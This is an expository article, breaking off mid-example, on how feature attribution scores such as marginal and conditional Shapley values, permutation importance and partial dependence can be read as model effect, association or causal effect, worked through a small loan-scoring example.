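# What "feature importance" means: causal effect, correlation and counterfactual sensitivity as readings of attribution scores

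## Background: what an attribution score is asked to say

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model by scoring how much each of its inputs mattered. Here, a model is a function that takes a list of values and returns a number. A bank's model might take facts about a loan applicant and return a credit score. Each input variable is a *feature*, such as an applicant's income, a pixel in an image or a word in a text. The *output*, written f(x), is the number the model returns for one case, where x stands for all of that case's feature values. It differs from the *target*, Y, which is the real quantity the model's builders trained it to predict, such as whether the applicant repays. An *attribution* is a set of scores, one per feature, meant to measure how much each feature contributed to an output or to the model's performance.

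Researchers who study the internal activity of neural networks also use "feature" to mean any meaningful piece of information they can extract from it, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out. The scores discussed here apply only to inputs.

A local attribution explains a single output. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of an individual patient's diagnosis. A global attribution describes the model over a whole population of cases. Global scores often measure how much worse the model's predictions become, across a dataset, when it loses access to a feature.

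Local and global scores can differ for the same feature without either being wrong. If a credit score rises with income up to a ceiling and stays flat above it, income matters to the model as a whole, but a small change in income does nothing for an applicant well above the ceiling. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines irrelevance separately at each scale. A feature is globally irrelevant if the model f does not depend on it anywhere, locally irrelevant if f does not depend on it in some neighbourhood of x, and irrelevant at a point if the slope of f with respect to it is zero at x. Global irrelevance implies local irrelevance, which implies a zero slope if f is smooth enough, but neither converse holds.

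### The loan example

Suppose a lender scores applicants on income (x1) and years of education (x2) to predict repayment. Both features are standardized to mean 0 and variance 1, so x1 = 1 means an income one standard deviation above average. The two features are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and so does any weighted sum of them), with a correlation of 0.8. The model is f = 3·x1, which takes education as an input but gives it no weight. The lender approves every applicant who scores above 2, which is about a quarter of them. One applicant has x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, so they score 3 and get a loan.

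Real credit models have many more inputs and more complicated formulas. This one is small enough that we can work out every kind of score by hand, and because we know the formula, any disagreement between two scores must come from a difference in what they measure.

### Four readings of "important"

Suppose the lender tells this applicant, "Your income was important for this decision." Several different claims could stand behind the sentence:

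- "Had we typed a different income into the model and left your other entries alone, it would have returned a different score." This is importance as *effect on the model*.
- "Knowing your income helps us guess your score, or guess whether you will repay." This is *association*.
- "If you actually earned more, your score would go up, or you would become likelier to repay." This is *effect in the world*.
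- "You, with everything else about your case as it was, would have had a different result on a different income." This is *counterfactual sensitivity*.

The sentences sound alike because all of them may well be true of income in a model built on income, but they need different evidence. Anyone with access to the model can check an effect on the model by running it twice. Checking an association requires data about applicants but no access to the model's workings. An effect in the world depends on what happens to people when their circumstances change, and one change can lead to others. For example, a person who studies for longer may end up earning more. Counterfactual sensitivity is about one result that has already occurred, and the answer also depends on whether "the result" means the score or the approval. For an applicant far above the approval bar, a slightly lower income would change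 the score but not the decision.

Raskutti and colleagues similarly distinguish four kinds of relevance: functional relevance (the effect on the model), statistical relevance, relevance to predictive risk (the best achievable predictions get worse without the feature), and causal relevance. Predictive risk falls under association here, because it also concerns what a feature tells you about the target. They consider these separate scientific questions with no single underlying quantity, so in their view it makes little sense to ask which method estimates "importance" best. Their treatment of fairness shows how much the choice can matter. Demographic parity requires a model's output to be statistically independent of a protected attribute such as sex, which forbids importance as association. Counterfactual fairness forbids any change in the output from an intervention on the attribute. A lender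 who deletes sex from the inputs removes its direct effect on the model but can still violate demographic parity if incomes differ between the sexes.

People do confuse the different readings of attribution scores. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) discusses a tool that assesses the risk of long-term unemployment. A high score for the feature "aged 56 or over" means that this feature pushes the algorithm towards a high risk assessment. A caseworker can easily take it to mean that being 56 or over causes long-term unemployment, which may or may not be true. The user study in *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations for lay users, found that people used importance rankings to choose which features to act on. *EUCA* recommended that interfaces warn users that changing an important feature may not change the real-world outcome.

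### Observing, setting and causal graphs

We need some notation to distinguish the readings. The *conditional expectation* E[Y | X = x] is the average of Y among the cases where X happens to equal x. In the loan example, applicants with an income of 1 have an average education of 0.8, written E[x2 | x1 = 1] = 0.8. The standard deviation of their education is 0.6, compared with 1 in the whole population. The relation is symmetric, so applicants with an education of 1 also have an average income of 0.8. We therefore can't tell what causes what from a conditional expectation alone.

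*Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) distinguishes associational concepts, which you can define from the joint distribution of the observed variables, from causal concepts, which you cannot. Correlation, regression and conditional independence are all associational. In Pearl's example, the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases does not determine whether treating the symptom would cure the disease. Every causal conclusion therefore rests on some causal assumption that observational data cannot test.

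Causal readings use Pearl's notion of an *intervention*, written do(X = x), in which someone sets X to x from outside the system, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. The system is described by one equation per variable, which gives the variable's value in terms of its causes. To compute the effect of do(X = x), we replace the equation for X with the constant x and leave the other equations unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill, where the knob sets the gas level, the gas and igniter set the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. Someone who sees a low flame on a lit grill can infer that the gas is low. If they instead force the flame to low by other means, the meat comes out rare but the gas level doesn't change, because an intervention on a variable changes its effects and not its causes.

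A randomised trial carries out such an intervention physically, because a coin flip replaces whatever would normally decide who gets the drug. Raskutti and colleagues prove that if chance alone assigns a feature's value, and each value under study has a nonzero probability, then the feature is associated with the target if and only if it affects the target. Outside that setting, a feature can be associated with the target without affecting it, or affect it without being associated with it.

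Counterfactuals go one step beyond interventions, from a population to a single case. The flame was high and the meat came out well done; had the flame been low, this meat would have been rare. A counterfactual takes what actually happened as given and changes one thing. In Pearl's notation, Y_x(u) is the value Y would take for individual u had X been x. Other traditions write the same ideas differently. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) compares the main causal frameworks and finds that they often lead to compatible conclusions.

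A *causal graph* represents the equations with an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. Larger graphs contain three basic patterns, which *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) treats as the archetypes of causal reasoning.

In a *chain*, education → income → repayment, education affects repayment through income. Education and repayment are associated across the population, but among people with the same income, knowing someone's education doesn't help predict repayment. Raskutti and colleagues use a chain to separate two kinds of relevance, since the first variable causes the outcome but adds nothing to a prediction that already uses the middle variable.

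In a *fork*, one cause has two effects, as in education ← family background → income. Education and income are then correlated even if neither influences the other, and the correlation disappears among people with the same background.

A *collider* is a common effect, such as approval in income → approval ← collateral. The two causes may be independent in the population but become associated once you select on the effect. In Pearl's example, two fair coins are tossed independently. If a witness reports that at least one came up tails, and you then learn that the first shows heads, you know that the second shows tails. Selection has a similar effect when a lender's records contain only approved applicants. The low-income applicants in those records mostly had good collateral, because otherwise they would have been rejected. A model trained on the records will therefore learn a correlation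 between income and collateral that may not exist in the wider population.

Data can distinguish some of these patterns but not others. In a collider, the outer variables are independent until you condition on the middle one, and no other arrangement of three variables has this property if there are no hidden common causes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, in a fork or a chain in either direction, the outer variables are dependent but become independent given the middle one. If the relations are linear and the noise is normally distributed, observations can't tell these arrangements apart. The loan example has the same ambiguity. Its correlation of 0.8 could arise because education raises income, because income pays for education, or because family background produces both. But these explanations give different answers to a causal question. E[x1 | do(x2 = 1)] is 0.8, the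 same as the conditional expectation, if education raises income and nothing else connects them, but it is 0 if family background accounts for the whole correlation.

No attribution method can solve this problem by examining the model and its training data more closely. A feature's effect on the model is easier to establish, and this difference explains an apparent conflict in the literature. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, hold that most attribution methods compute associational quantities, which become causal only under assumptions about the origin of the data that people rarely state. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, treat attribution as a causal problem but need almost no assumptions, because they distinguish a person's true feature from the number entered into the algorithm. That number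 causes the output because the program computes the output from it, and anyone running the program can set it to any value, however the real quantities are related. Sarpong and Commey's warning therefore applies to claims about true features, while Janzing and colleagues justify a claim about the program.

### What it means not to know a feature

Measuring how much a feature contributed requires a comparison. Janzing and colleagues observe that calling an input responsible for an output makes no sense until someone has specified what the input might have been instead. This alternative input is the *baseline*. Sarpong and Commey list the usual choices: a vector of zeros, the population mean, a random draw from the training data, or something suited to the type of data, such as a blurred copy of an image.

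Many methods make the comparison by removing features. Covert and colleagues show that 26 existing methods do this, and trace the approach to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two situations that are alike except for one factor. A model, however, generally can't run with an input missing. For example, the formula 3·x1 can't be computed without a value for x1, the income. The designer of a method therefore has to define what the model returns when only some features are known. This definition is the *value function*, v(S), where S is the set of known features. Some designers replace the missing features with zeros, some average the output over many possible values, and some train a separate model for every subset of features. Covert and colleagues count the handling of missing features as one of three choices behind every removal-based method. The other two are which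 quantity to explain (one output, or the error over a dataset) and how to summarize the values v(S) as one number per feature.

The most influential answer to the last of these comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley devised it in the early 1950s to divide the winnings of a group among its members. In the words of Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, it measures a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For attribution, the players are features and the winnings are the difference between the output and the baseline. With d features, the *Shapley value* of feature j is

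$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{j\}} \frac{1}{d\binom{d-1}{|S|}} \,\bigl[\, v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S) \,\bigr]$$

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out j. The bracket is the amount that j adds when the features in S are already known, and the fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before j. So the Shapley value is j's average contribution over all orderings.

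With two features there are only two orders. Suppose a model prices flats from floor area and location, and for one flat the value function gives 200 (in thousands) with nothing known, 250 with the area known, 230 with the location known and 300 with both. Area adds 50 if it comes first and 70 if it comes second, when the value rises from 230 to 300. Its Shapley value is the average, 60. Location adds 30 if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, which averages to 40. The two scores add up to 100, the difference between 200 and 300.

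Simpler summaries don't always sum to the total. Removing one feature at a time from the full set gives area 70 and location 50, which together exceed the total by 20. If we instead add one feature at a time to the empty set, the scores are 50 and 30, which fall short by 20. This 20 arises only when both features are known, and the Shapley value splits it evenly between them. The Shapley value is the only rule that always meets four conditions: the scores sum to the total, features that contribute identically get equal scores, a feature that never adds anything gets zero, and the scores for a sum of two games are the sums of the scores for each game. However, as Raskutti and colleagues stress, a score of zero doesn't guarantee that a feature never adds anything. A feature that adds 50 in one order and subtracts 50 in the other also averages to zero.

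This arithmetic takes v as given, but v can be defined in several ways. The *marginal* Shapley value draws the missing features from the population regardless of the known ones. The *conditional* Shapley value draws them from cases that share the known values. The *causal* Shapley value draws them from the distribution that would result if someone intervened to set the known ones. Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal version, and Covert and colleagues defend the conditional one. These two versions are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent, which income and education are not.

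For the loan applicant, the model's average output is 0 when neither feature is known, and its output is 3 when both are known, so the scores for income and education must sum to 3. It is less clear what v should be when only education is known, because computing 3·x1 requires an income. The rule used to supply that income determines whether education receives any of the 3 points.

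## Importance as the effect of an input on the model's output

Suppose we know an applicant's education but not their income. The most literal way to find out what the lender's model returns is to run it many times with that education, each time using the income of a randomly chosen applicant, and average the outputs. This treats importance as the effect of an input on the model's output.

The case for this reading is clearest in an audit. Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, imagine a moving company that screens job applicants with software. Gender and the ability to lift heavy weights are both inputs, and they correlate with each other and with the hiring decisions, so finding out which of them the software uses requires an experiment on it. The answer matters legally because an employer might defend a lifting requirement as a business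 necessity. The software approves 20% of the women. When an analyst replaces the gender entry in each woman's record with a random value, the number approved stays the same. When she does this with lifting ability instead, women's hiring rises by 20%. She concludes that lifting ability has more influence than gender on whether this software approves women.

To define influence in general, we pick a quantity of interest Q, such as one person's result, a group's approval rate or the gap between two groups' rates. The influence of input j is

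$$\iota(j) = Q(X) - Q(X_{-j}U_j)$$

where X is the original input and X₋ⱼUⱼ is the same input with feature j replaced by an independent random draw from the population. Take the loan applicant from the first section, whose score of 3 clears the approval bar of 2. With a random income in place of their own, they would get the loan about a quarter of the time, so income has an influence of about 0.75 on their approval. Education has an influence of 0.

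Datta and colleagues compared this measure with measures of association on two datasets, predicting high income from US census data and arrests from a survey of young Americans. They trained four kinds of classifier on each dataset, once with gender as an input and once without. For logistic regression on the census data, the correlation between gender and the output was 0.218 with gender as an input and 0.215 without it. In several other cases, the association rose when they removed gender. The influence of gender on the census classifier fell from 0.036 to exactly 0, because a program that never receives gender can't respond to a change in it. The small change in the associations is more informative, because an auditor who had only those numbers could not have told the two classifiers apart.

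Other inputs can still act as proxies for gender, and the same method helps find them if we let Q be the gap between the sexes. In the census classifier, marital status influenced that gap more than sex did.

Randomising one input at a time can miss inputs that matter only together. Consider a classifier that outputs yes only for people who are both old and have a high income. For someone young with a low income, changing either input alone leaves the output at no. Datta and colleagues found that, for more than half of the 19,537 people they evaluated, no single input influenced the outcome. They therefore randomised whole sets of inputs and used the Shapley value to average each input's contribution over the sets. Suppose that half the population is old, half has a high income, and the two are independent. The classifier then outputs yes for a quarter of people, so the young, low-income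 person's result is 1/4 below the average, and age and income each get a score of −1/8.

### The argument from program inputs

Janzing and colleagues gave this practice a formal justification, though they credit Datta and colleagues with already having all the ideas, at least implicitly. They argued against the theory behind SHAP, a popular software package for computing Shapley values, which called for the conditional version. Their argument relies on distinguishing the real feature from the number entered into the program.

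X̃ⱼ denotes the j-th real feature, such as the applicant's income, and Xⱼ denotes the number in the program's j-th input field. Normally the two are equal, because someone copies the first into the second. The program then computes f(X₁, …, X_d). The real features may cause one another, share hidden causes or be effects of the target. We don't need to know which, because they can affect the output only through the input fields.

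Now intervene on the inputs in some set S. For every j in S, the equation Xⱼ = X̃ⱼ gives way to Xⱼ = xⱼ. The remaining inputs, which we write as S̄, still copy the real features. The real features themselves stay as they were, because typing a higher income into a form doesn't give anyone more education. The inputs in S̄ therefore keep the joint distribution p that they have in the population, and the average output is

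$$E[f \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \int f(x_S, x_{\bar S})\, p(x_{\bar S})\, dx_{\bar S} = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

The expression on the right is the marginal expectation, which the marginal Shapley value uses as its value function v(S). The conditional expectation, which has p(x_S̄ | x_S) in place of p(x_S̄), describes the scores we would observe if we left applicants' forms unchanged. Applicants with an education of 1 would tend to have high scores, but only because they also tend to have high incomes.

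The intervention breaks the dependence between the inputs we set and the rest, but not the dependence among the rest. That remaining dependence affects the scores in an example from *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019). Two binary features are always equal, either both 0 or both 1, each with probability 1/2, and f = x₁·x₂. With nothing set, the average output is 1/2. If we instead drew the two features independently, both would be 1 only a quarter of the time, so the average would be 1/4. The scores for the input (1, 1) would then sum to 3/4 instead of 1/2.

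The derivation is hard to fault if the question is about the program. But "do" here means typing a number into the income field, so the result doesn't tell applicants what would happen if they actually earned more. Someone who wants to know what a feature indicates about an applicant can accept the derivation and still prefer a different value function.

### Two identical features

Janzing and colleagues illustrate the difference with two binary features that are always equal, each value having probability 1/2, and the model f = x₁. The program ignores the second feature entirely. The two rules for missing features give these values of v:

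| Known features | Conditioning | Marginalising |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ | x₁ | x₁ |
| x₂ | x₂, which equals x₁ | 1/2 |
| both | x₁ | x₁ |

They differ only in the third row. If we condition on x₂, we also learn x₁, so we know the output. If we set x₂, we still have to draw x₁ from the whole population, where it averages 1/2.

Under conditioning, the second feature adds x₁ − 1/2 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second. Its Shapley value is the average of these,

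$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}) + 0\right] = \frac{x_1}{2} - \frac{1}{4}$$

which is never zero. In a case where both features are 1, the output is 1/2 above the average, and each feature gets 1/4. Under marginalising, the second feature adds nothing in either order, so it gets 0 and the first gets the whole 1/2.

The Shapley value gives zero to a feature that never adds anything to v. The conditional result is consistent with this guarantee, because the second feature does add something to the conditional v even though f ignores it. If v is computed by marginalising instead, any feature that f ignores scores zero. Setting such a feature j can't change any average output, so v(S ∪ {j}) = v(S) for every S.

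Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a linear model that predicts how diabetes progresses, trained on data from 442 patients. The model used only three of its ten features, yet the conditional scores for the other seven were not zero. They point out that in a fairness audit, such a score could make someone think a model responds to a feature it doesn't use. Some of their result comes from how they estimated the conditional averages. They looked for patients with exactly the same values, and few patients match exactly when features are continuous. In the identical-features example, the unused feature still gets a share even though there is no such estimation problem.

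Marginalising also has a drawback. To get 1/2 in the third row, we have to run the program on inputs that never occur in the data, such as x₁ = 0 with x₂ = 1.

### Linear models and the loan applicant

For a linear model, f = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d, marginal Shapley values have a simple formula. Before we set feature j, its average contribution to the output is βⱼμⱼ, where μⱼ is the feature's population mean. Afterwards it is βⱼxⱼ. The difference is the same whichever other features we have already set, so every order gives the same answer:

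$$\phi_j = \beta_j (x_j - \mu_j)$$

Correlations between features don't appear in the formula. In the loan model, income has a weight of 3 and education a weight of 0, and both features have a mean of 0. The applicant has x₁ = x₂ = 1, so income scores 3·(1 − 0) = 3 and education scores 0·(1 − 0) = 0.

We can check this against the value function. The average output is 0 with no inputs set and 3 with income set to 1. With education set to 1, the average stays at 0 because the incomes still come from the whole population. All 3 points therefore go to income, and the correlation of 0.8 between income and education has no effect.

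A feature that the model ignores always gets a marginal score of zero, so a nonzero score proves that the model uses the feature. But a score of zero doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature. If a model used only income, an applicant with exactly average income would still get a score of zero for income.

Janzing and colleagues also tested the two rules numerically in 2019, on linear models with simulated data and with smartphone sensor readings. For the smartphone test, they picked four features at random from a dataset of 561, trained a linear model to predict one of them from the other three, and computed the scores for a random case. They repeated this 1,000 times. They counted any departure from βⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ) as an error, and the marginal scores came out closer. But that formula is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so the conditional scores could not have come out closer.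 The experiment shows how far apart the two scores can be on real data, but not which one to prefer. That choice depends on the earlier argument about program inputs.

### Permutation importance and partial dependence

Two older methods also set an input without regard to the others, though neither mentions causes in its definition.

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model predicts when one of its inputs becomes useless. In practice, we shuffle one column of the dataset, so that each applicant gets somebody else's income but keeps their own education and their own repayment record. Then we measure the model's error again. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the result, which they call model reliance, as a ratio:

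$$MR_j = \frac{E\,[L(Y, f(X'_j, X_{-j}))]}{E\,[L(Y, f(X))]}$$

Here L is the loss (a measure of prediction error), X₋ⱼ is all the features except j, and X′ⱼ is the value of feature j from an independently drawn case. The shuffled feature keeps its population distribution but carries no information about Y. The ratio is 1 if shuffling the feature leaves the loss unchanged and 2 if it doubles the loss.

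Suppose the lender later gives each borrower a repayment score on the same scale as the model's output, and that the model's errors average zero, are independent of income and have a mean square of 9. Replacing a borrower's income with that of another borrower chosen at random changes the output by three times the difference between two independent incomes. The variance of that change is 9·2 = 18, so the mean squared error rises from 9 to 27, a ratio of 3. For education the ratio is 1, because the model ignores that column, so shuffling it changes nothing.

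Partial dependence shows how the average prediction changes with one feature. To compute it at an income of v, we set everyone's income to v, leave their other entries alone, run the model on the whole dataset and average the outputs. Repeating this for many values of v gives a curve. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, defined it as

$$PD_j(v) = E[f(v, X_{-j})]$$

He advised against averaging only over cases that really have the value v, because the curve would then also reflect the feature's associations with the other features. If the model is the sum of a term in feature j and a term in the other features, the marginal-average curve equals the first term up to a constant. In the loan model, the curve for income is the line 3v, and the curve for education is flat at 0.

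The partial dependence of feature j equals Janzing and colleagues' E[f | do(Xⱼ = v)], so it is also the marginal value function for the set containing only j. For permutation importance, we keep the other features fixed and average the loss, rather than the output, over random values of j. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, note that the partial dependence formula also matches one that Pearl uses for causal effects in the world, though reading it that way requires further assumptions about how the real features are related.

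Permutation importance measures a change in loss, so it can miss a feature's effect on the output. Suppose the lender's model were 3x₁ + w, where w is a number based on the last digit of the application form and is unrelated to income or repayment. Shuffling w would change most applicants' scores, but the average error on new applicants would stay the same because the shuffled values would predict repayment no worse than the original ones. Permutation importance would therefore give w a ratio of 1, even though the partial dependence of the output on w would be a sloping line. Zhao and Hastie list a feature's impact on the output and its contribution to accuracy as separate notions of importance, and put permutation importance under the second.

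All these methods require running the model on chosen inputs, which outsiders often can't do. Fisher and colleagues could not do it with COMPAS, a proprietary system that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. Instead, they considered a broad class of substitute models that predict the COMPAS scores, and found the highest and lowest reliance on race and sex among those that predicted well. COMPAS's own reliance lies within that range if at least one of these accurate substitutes relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does. They concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the score. They needed a range because two models can predict equally well while relying on different inputs, so this kind of importance is specific to one model.

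### Dependence on the reference population

If importance is a fact about the program, it seems odd that the scores should depend on who else is in the data. Sundararajan and Najmi press this point with the model f = x₁ + x₂. The two features are independent. The first equals 2 with probability p and 1 otherwise, and the second equals 2 with probability q and 1 otherwise. The case to explain is (2, 2). Since the means are 1 + p and 1 + q, the scores are

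$$\phi_1 = 2 - (1 + p) = 1 - p, \qquad \phi_2 = 2 - (1 + q) = 1 - q$$

If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, the first feature gets 0.1 and the second gets 0.9, even though both play the same role in the formula and have the same value. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this a violation of symmetry, the requirement that such features get the same score. Using conditional Shapley values wouldn't change these scores, because the features are independent.

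Janzing and colleagues reply that the unequal scores make sense. The scores measure how much each feature contributes to the difference between this output and the average output, and a feature contributes more when its value is further from its average. Nine cases in ten have x₁ = 2, so that value does little to distinguish this case from the others. We would say that a feature exactly at its mean contributed nothing to the difference.

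The reply works for someone who wants to know why an output is unusual, but it means that a marginal score describes the model and a population together. In the loan example, changing the population can reverse the score's sign. Our applicant gets +3 for income when compared with all applicants, but they might want to be compared with the people who got loans. The average income in that group is about 1.26, so income then scores 3·(1 − 1.26), or about −0.8. Both scores are correct, but a report that gives either one is incomplete unless it names the comparison group. Education scores 0 for any choice of population because the model ignores it.

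We could avoid relying on a population by using the functional relevance that Raskutti and colleagues define, which depends only on f. They measure it by the largest change in output that changing one feature alone can produce. If incomes run from −3 to 3, income's functional relevance in the loan model is 18. But this figure is the same for every applicant, so we can't use it to explain why this applicant scored 3.

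The other option is to choose the comparison to suit the question. Datta and colleagues allow the replacement values to come from any distribution, including a single fixed case. To explain why person A got a different result from person B, we can replace A's entries with B's. Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a single baseline when there is a good candidate, and otherwise average over random baselines. For a rejected loan applicant, they suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on everything the applicant can't change, such as age. Age then scores zero, and the explanation covers only what the applicant could act on, such as finishing high school. This suits the applicant but would mislead a regulator, because with this baseline age would score zero even if the model heavily penalised older applicants.

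## Importance as statistical association

Education received an attribution score of 0 for the loan applicant because changing it in the lender's program does not change the output. On the association reading, education is still important. People with more education tend to earn more, so a clerk who saw only the applicant's education could guess the program's output fairly well.

Two groups of researchers defend versions of this reading. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, ask what we can learn about the model's output from a feature's value. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, ask whether the feature has any association with the target, and object to methods that assign importance to features with no such association.

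### Conditional Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP and defined its value function as the model's average output among the cases that share the known values:

$$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$$

The Shapley values of this v are the conditional Shapley values. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, give a reason for this choice of v: v(S) is the best guess of the output, judged by squared error, for someone who knows only the features in S. A feature's score is therefore the amount by which learning its value changes the best guess, averaged over all the orders in which we could learn the features.

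For the loan applicant, the best guess with nothing known is the average output, 0. With income known, it is 3. With only education known, it is 3 times the average income of applicants who have an education of 1. That average equals the correlation, 0.8, so v(education) = 3·0.8 = 2.4, and the scores are

$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(3 - 0) + (3 - 2.4)\right] = 1.8$$

$$\phi_{\text{education}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(2.4 - 0) + (3 - 3)\right] = 1.2$$

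Learning education first moves the guess from 0 to 2.4, but learning it after income doesn't change the guess. If the correlation is ρ, education scores 1.5ρ and income scores 3 − 1.5ρ. At ρ = 0 these equal the marginal scores, 0 for education and 3 for income. As ρ approaches 1, both scores approach 1.5.

A second applicant with the same income but an education of −1 also gets 3 from the program. From their education, we would have guessed −2.4, so education scores −1.2 and income scores 4.2. The program treats the two applicants identically, but their scores differ because the second applicant's result is more surprising to someone who knows their education. The scores make sense as a description of what we can learn from the form, though there is a separate dispute over whether a feature that the model ignores deserves any credit.

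Lundberg and Lee defined these scores with a conditional average, but to simplify the calculation they mostly assumed that the features are independent and used the marginal average instead. For the loan applicant, education scores 1.2 under their definition and 0 under this approximation. The marginal version is still widely used because it is much simpler to compute and has convenient software, according to *shapr* (2025), which presents a software package for conditional Shapley values. Two reports of "SHAP values" for the same model can therefore disagree even if both are calculated correctly.

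Aas and colleagues warned that, with highly dependent features, the independence assumption "may give a completely wrong answer". They tested this in 2019 on simulated data for which they could compute the exact conditional Shapley values. In one test they fitted a linear model to three normally distributed features and varied the correlation between them from 0 to 0.98. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose method, did well when the features were independent, but every alternative they tested beat it once the correlation exceeded 0.05.

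"Wrong" here means far from the conditional Shapley value. Janzing and colleagues had taken the marginal formula as the truth in their own test. Each test favoured the version its designers had chosen as the standard, so neither can settle which version is preferable. Aas and colleagues did establish that, for dependent features, other methods come closer than Kernel SHAP to the quantity Lundberg and Lee had defined. In the loan example, the marginal and conditional scores differ by 1.5ρ, so the gap grows with the strength of the correlation.

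### Estimating the conditional averages

The loan calculation took one line because we know the joint distribution of income and education. A real lender has only past records. To estimate the average output for applicants with a given income, education, age and debt, the lender would ideally average over past applicants who match on all four. Exact matches are rare, and as Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, even near matches run out as the number of features grows. As the lender accepts looser matches, the estimate reflects less of the dependence between the features, until every applicant counts as a match and the estimate equals the marginal average.

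The lender also needs a separate average for almost every subset of the features. With 20 features there are more than a million subsets.

Aas and colleagues proposed four ways to estimate the averages:

- Treat all the features as jointly normal, so that a standard formula gives the distribution of the missing features.
- Keep each feature's actual distribution, but model the dependence between features as if it came from normal variables (a Gaussian copula).
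- Average over the training cases, giving more weight to those closest to the applicant on the known features.
- Use the closest cases when only a few features are known, and one of the two normal-based methods otherwise.

They added the combination because weighting by closeness worked very well with up to about three known features and fell behind after that.

Olsen and colleagues compared a wider range of methods. Some train a generative model to fill in the missing features. Others use regression, training a second model to predict f(x) from the known features alone. This works because the conditional average is the prediction with the smallest squared error. Olsen and colleagues recommend the normal-type formulas when these describe the data almost correctly, and otherwise generative models or regression models similar in form to the model under study. Regression is slow to train but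 then explains new cases quickly, while methods that simulate the missing features train faster but explain more slowly.

All of these estimates are hard to check. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that the true conditional averages are unknown except in very simple cases, such as simulated normal data. If education gets a surprisingly high score, the lender can't easily tell whether education is informative about the output or the estimate is poor. Marginal averages don't have this problem, because the lender can compute them by running the program on shuffled records.

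Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, addresses another gap, the lack of reliable confidence intervals for conditional scores. The method applies to a global score whose value function is minus the mean squared error of the best guess:

$$V(S) = -E\left[(f(X) - v(S))^2\right]$$

In the loan example, the error of the best guess is 9 with nothing known, 3.24 with education known and 0 with income known. Income therefore scores (9 + 3.24)/2 = 6.12 and education scores (5.76 + 0)/2 = 2.88. The two scores add up to the variance of the output. Learning another feature can't make the best guess worse on average, so no contribution is negative and contributions can't cancel out. Unlike a local Shapley value of 0, a global score of 0 therefore means that the feature never adds information about the output.

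We estimate v(S) by averaging over simulated draws of the missing features. Squaring the error also squares the simulation noise, which makes the error look too large. Gnasso splits the draws into two independent halves and multiplies the error from one half by the error from the other, so the noise averages out.

With 500 cases and five independent features, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true score in 91% to 96% of simulations. When two of the features had a correlation of 0.9, the rates for those two fell to 73% and 68%, and larger samples did not fix this. The rates also fell, to 80% and 88%, when the estimator was based on the wrong form of dependence between the two features. So the intervals are least reliable for strongly dependent features, where the choice between conditional and marginal scores also matters most. Gnasso recommends giving nearly collinear features a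 single group score.

The tests can still give decisive results when the correlation is more moderate. Gnasso simulated the model f = 2x₁ + x₃ with an extra feature x₂, which the model ignores but which has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. The true conditional importance of x₂ is 1.28, and its marginal importance is exactly 0. The test detected the conditional importance in all 60 simulated datasets. Gnasso treats the two measures as answers to different questions, so a significant result shows that a feature carries information about the output but does not show whether the model uses it.

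### Requiring an association with the target

All these scores describe the model's output, which may have little to do with the target. If a bad model scored applicants by the last digit of their form number, that digit would get all the importance, which would be correct as a description of the output. But Haufe and colleagues observe that people usually want explanations so they can check a model against expert knowledge, make scientific discoveries or find out what to change to get a better outcome. For example, a radiologist who learns that a cancer diagnosis relied on tissue unrelated to cancer may dismiss the model as wrong.

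Haufe and colleagues argue that a method can serve these purposes only if it has the *statistical association property*. Writing eⱼ for the score of feature j, the property is

$$e_j \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \text{ is not independent of } Y$$

A method must give 0 to any feature that isn't associated with the target, but it may also give 0 to one that is. If repayment rises with income, education is associated with repayment too, so a score of either 0 or 1.2 for education is acceptable. Haufe and colleagues call the property necessary but not sufficient.

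### Suppressors

It may seem that a good model would never use a feature unrelated to its target. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a simple example in which the best model has to. Suppose that a signal z is either 1 or −1, and that the target is y = z. One sensor records the signal plus some noise, x₁ = z + η. A second sensor records only the noise, x₂ = η. The best model is

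$$f = x_1 - x_2 = z$$

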